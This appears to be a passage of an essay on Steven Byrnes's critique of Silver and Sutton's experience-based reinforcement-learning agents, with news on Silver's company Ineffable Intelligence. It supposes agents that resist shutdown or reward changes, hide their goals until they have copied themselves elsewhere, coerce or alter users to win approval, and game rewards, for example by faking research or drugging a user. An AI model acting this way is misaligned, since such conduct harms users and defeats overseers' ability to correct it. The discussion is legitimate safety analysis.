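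In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest treating human feedback as the agent's single overall objective and the measured signals only as a means to it. Byrnes replies that a sufficiently capable agent could get better feedback by threatening the user, or by changing her so that she is easier to please.

### A drug that the agent never tries

Even a perfect reward might not produce an agent that wants what it rewards. Many reinforcement learning agents do not consult the reward when they make a plan, because they receive it only after they act. They rely on a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will lead to. Training corrects the estimate after each result. In a simplified form that ignores later rewards, the rule is

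new estimate = old estimate + α·(reward − old estimate),

where α sets how quickly the agent learns.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent's learned goals fit its training but lead to unintended behavior in new situations. Byrnes thinks the clearest examples come from people. Many people avoid highly addictive drugs that they would enjoy. In his terms, the brain's reward function would give the drug a positive score, but the value function, which determines the decision, gives it a negative one.

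Suppose someone estimates the reward for taking the drug at −5, but the actual reward would be +10. If she took it once, with α = 0.5, her estimate would rise to −5 + 0.5 × 15 = 2.5, and she would probably take it again. But because her estimate is −5, she never takes it and never gets the feedback that would change her estimate. Some people go further and change the reward itself, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

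Avoiding the drug is wise from the person's own point of view. But a programmer who wrote the reward function would be in the position of the brain's reward system, facing an agent that avoids what the programmer rewards and edits the reward to suit itself. The agent's estimate of future reward is strictly a belief, but it determines what the agent pursues, so an error in it can have the same effect as an error in values, judged by what the programmer intended.

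In the comments, Byrnes conceded that this kind of error usually corrects itself if the agent keeps learning. If a new plan looks good because of a faulty estimate, the agent tries it, gets a poor reward and revises the estimate. He made exceptions for plans that cannot be undone, such as the agent copying itself to another computer, and for situations that the agent deliberately avoids. This correction gives Silver and Sutton's agents an advantage over a model that stops learning before its release, but it only brings their estimates closer to the reward, so it does not help if the reward is wrong.

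### When the agent can plan around repair

Reinforcement learning researchers already deal with faulty rewards by trial and error. In the game CoastRunners, an agent meant to race a boat instead spun it in circles while it was on fire, because this scored more points. The designers can switch the agent off, add rewards for passing points along the course, and train it again. Byrnes expects this method to work well for some time and to bring its users impressive results and large profits.

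Correction by programmers stops working once an agent can plan around it. An agent that expects its programmers to switch it off if they dislike its plans can prepare for that, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide what it wants until it has copies of itself elsewhere. The programmers' earlier repairs may make this harder to notice, because programmers who train away every clumsy attempt at deception may conclude that they have solved the problem.

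Silver and Sutton's answer to the paperclip example depends on the same method, since somebody has to express concern and the reward has to change in response. An agent that wants paperclips under its present reward has a reason to prevent that change, just as Bensinger's agent refuses the pill that would alter its preferences. The upper level would work only while the agent could not interfere with it or did not want to.

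Byrnes considers rewarding only short-term results, which would give the agent less reason to seize control. But the agent would then lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton regard as a main advantage of their agents. He points out that other DeepMind researchers, working on a method called MONA, treat strategies that people cannot understand as a danger to avoid, while Silver and Sutton hope for them. Byrnes thinks the same strategies make an agent both more useful and less safe.

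### Could the problem block progress first?

One commenter suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might reply that the sketch is incomplete, but that researchers will be able to improve it through ordinary work before any agent is capable of a catastrophe. On this view, alignment is a normal engineering problem, and it makes sense to spend most effort on capabilities. Byrnes answered that nobody knows whether the problem has a practical solution, and that if it has none, the research should not continue. The disagreement then depends on whether the warning signs come early enough and whether developers understand them, which neither Byrnes nor the commenter could show.

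Another commenter argued that reward hacking would hold back capabilities before it became dangerous. AlphaZero could teach itself chess because it had no way to fake a win, but an agent can fake success in research. An agent rewarded for good papers might learn to write papers that look right but are wrong. Its developers would therefore have to solve much of the problem of specifying what they want before the agent became a useful scientist.

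Byrnes replied that people could wait before giving the reward. Suppose someone asks an agent to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only when the money is in the bank and she has checked how it got there. The agent would have to cope with very infrequent rewards, but Byrnes thinks any highly capable agent will be able to. She doesn't need to understand the agent's work, just as she can tell whether an umbrella keeps her dry without knowing how to make one.

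This answer is convincing where the customer eventually finds out whether the product works, but weaker where she may never find out. Byrnes himself says that the button would not produce trustworthy research on alignment, because mistaken arguments about alignment often persuade people. According to a further comment, developers would have to solve reward hacking if it stopped agents from doing AI research at all, so the dangerous case is one where agents can speed up AI research but not yet the research that would make AI safe.

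A more technical objection is that an agent learns its values early, while it is still too weak to force anyone to praise it. By the time it becomes powerful, it may have learned to value satisfying people honestly. Byrnes compares this to predicting that AlphaZero would never sacrifice its queen because it learned early that losing the queen is bad. AlphaZero did learn this, but its reward depended on winning, so further training taught it the exceptions. The comparison works for an agent that keeps exploring and keeps being rewarded for praise however it gets it. But an agent that already cared about honesty might avoid exploring coercion, as people avoid the drug, and goal misgeneralization would then protect its users. Byrnes accepts that the two faults could cancel out, but sees no reason to expect it.

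### Silver's company

Silver has since founded a company to pursue the idea. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reported in January that Silver had left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest first funding round ever in Europe. In June it chose Google as its supplier of computing power, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

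Ineffable intends to go further than *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which lets agents start with some human data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" with no pretraining and no imitation, which is supposed to discover everything from motor skills to new mathematics through its own experience. Silver has a precedent in AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games and became much stronger than the version trained on them. But Go has an exact reward that can't be faked, and the commenter said most other subjects lack one.

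Ineffable Intelligence had shown no results by the autumn of 2026. *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, a set of forecasts FutureSearch made that summer, found no paper, demonstration, benchmark score or timetable, and put the most likely date for a first result around February 2028. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that six experienced researchers and managers had joined the company, which confirmed this but declined to say more. So outsiders cannot yet judge whether the company will use the two-level scheme, or what it will reward its agents for.

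Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn in "a world built to teach it", which suggests a simulation. A simulation would remove two of the safety benefits that Silver and Sutton claimed. Simulated experiments can run as fast as the computers allow, so they would not slow the agent's learning. Unless real people take part, nobody in the simulation can be distressed by what the agent does. The simulation's designers would have to decide in advance what counts as harm, and the agent would meet real users only after most of its learning was done.

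Sutton has instead cofounded Oak Lab, which aims, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, to build agents that never stop learning. He and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep revising what it believes. The same reasoning suggests that the agent's designers could not simulate every situation in which its values might prove wrong.

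### A learner with no human values

An agent that never read human text would avoid many of the faults described earlier. It would not have learned to rank Japanese lives above American ones, as GPT-4o did, or to play selfish characters, and it would have read no stories about treacherous AI. It might also avoid errors so widespread that no rater would think to correct them, as animism once was in physics.

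A learner can have bad values without copying them from anyone. For example, an agent rewarded for lengthening its user's sleep might drug her if the reward counts drugged sleep as sleep. The agent need not be cruel, or even know what cruelty is. Judged by what its designers intended, its indifference to whether she is drugged is as much a value error as malice would be.

The loss of good human values is harder to make up for. Someone who asks a language model to improve her fitness does not have to say that she doesn't want to be drugged, because the model has learned from people who take this for granted. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that designers of reinforcement learning agents will have to write rewards in code instead of ordinary language, and that agents will again pursue goals in ways their users would reject. Silver and Sutton could include a language model in the reward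 function to interpret what the user means by "fitness". That might well help, but it would bring the good and bad values in human text back into the scheme.

A commenter on Byrnes's first essay concluded that an agent's own reinforcement learning cannot teach it to care about the world, and that this care must come from its design or from imitation. Byrnes is more hopeful. He argues that people also learn by reinforcement, and some are both brilliant and kind, so a reward function that produces kindness probably exists. The human reward function seems to respond to what a person is thinking about, such as a friend in pain, as well as to what she does and what happens to her. Nobody yet knows how it does this, and a reward computed from steps and heart rate has no such mechanism.

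Interacting with other agents might provide part of what is missing. Wojciech Czarnecki, who leads Ineffable's science team, previously worked on agents that learned to play capture the flag in teams. Agents that share a reward have good reason to help one another. But they may help only to win, in which case they would have no reason to help anyone outside the team.

Human text contains objections to cruelty as well as cruelty itself. British abolitionists could appeal to readers who already hated cruelty but had not thought about how sugar was produced. Trainers can likewise strengthen a concern for others that a language model has picked up from human text. An agent that learned only from measurements would have no such concern, so its trainers would have to create it through the reward before the agent could stop them from retraining it.
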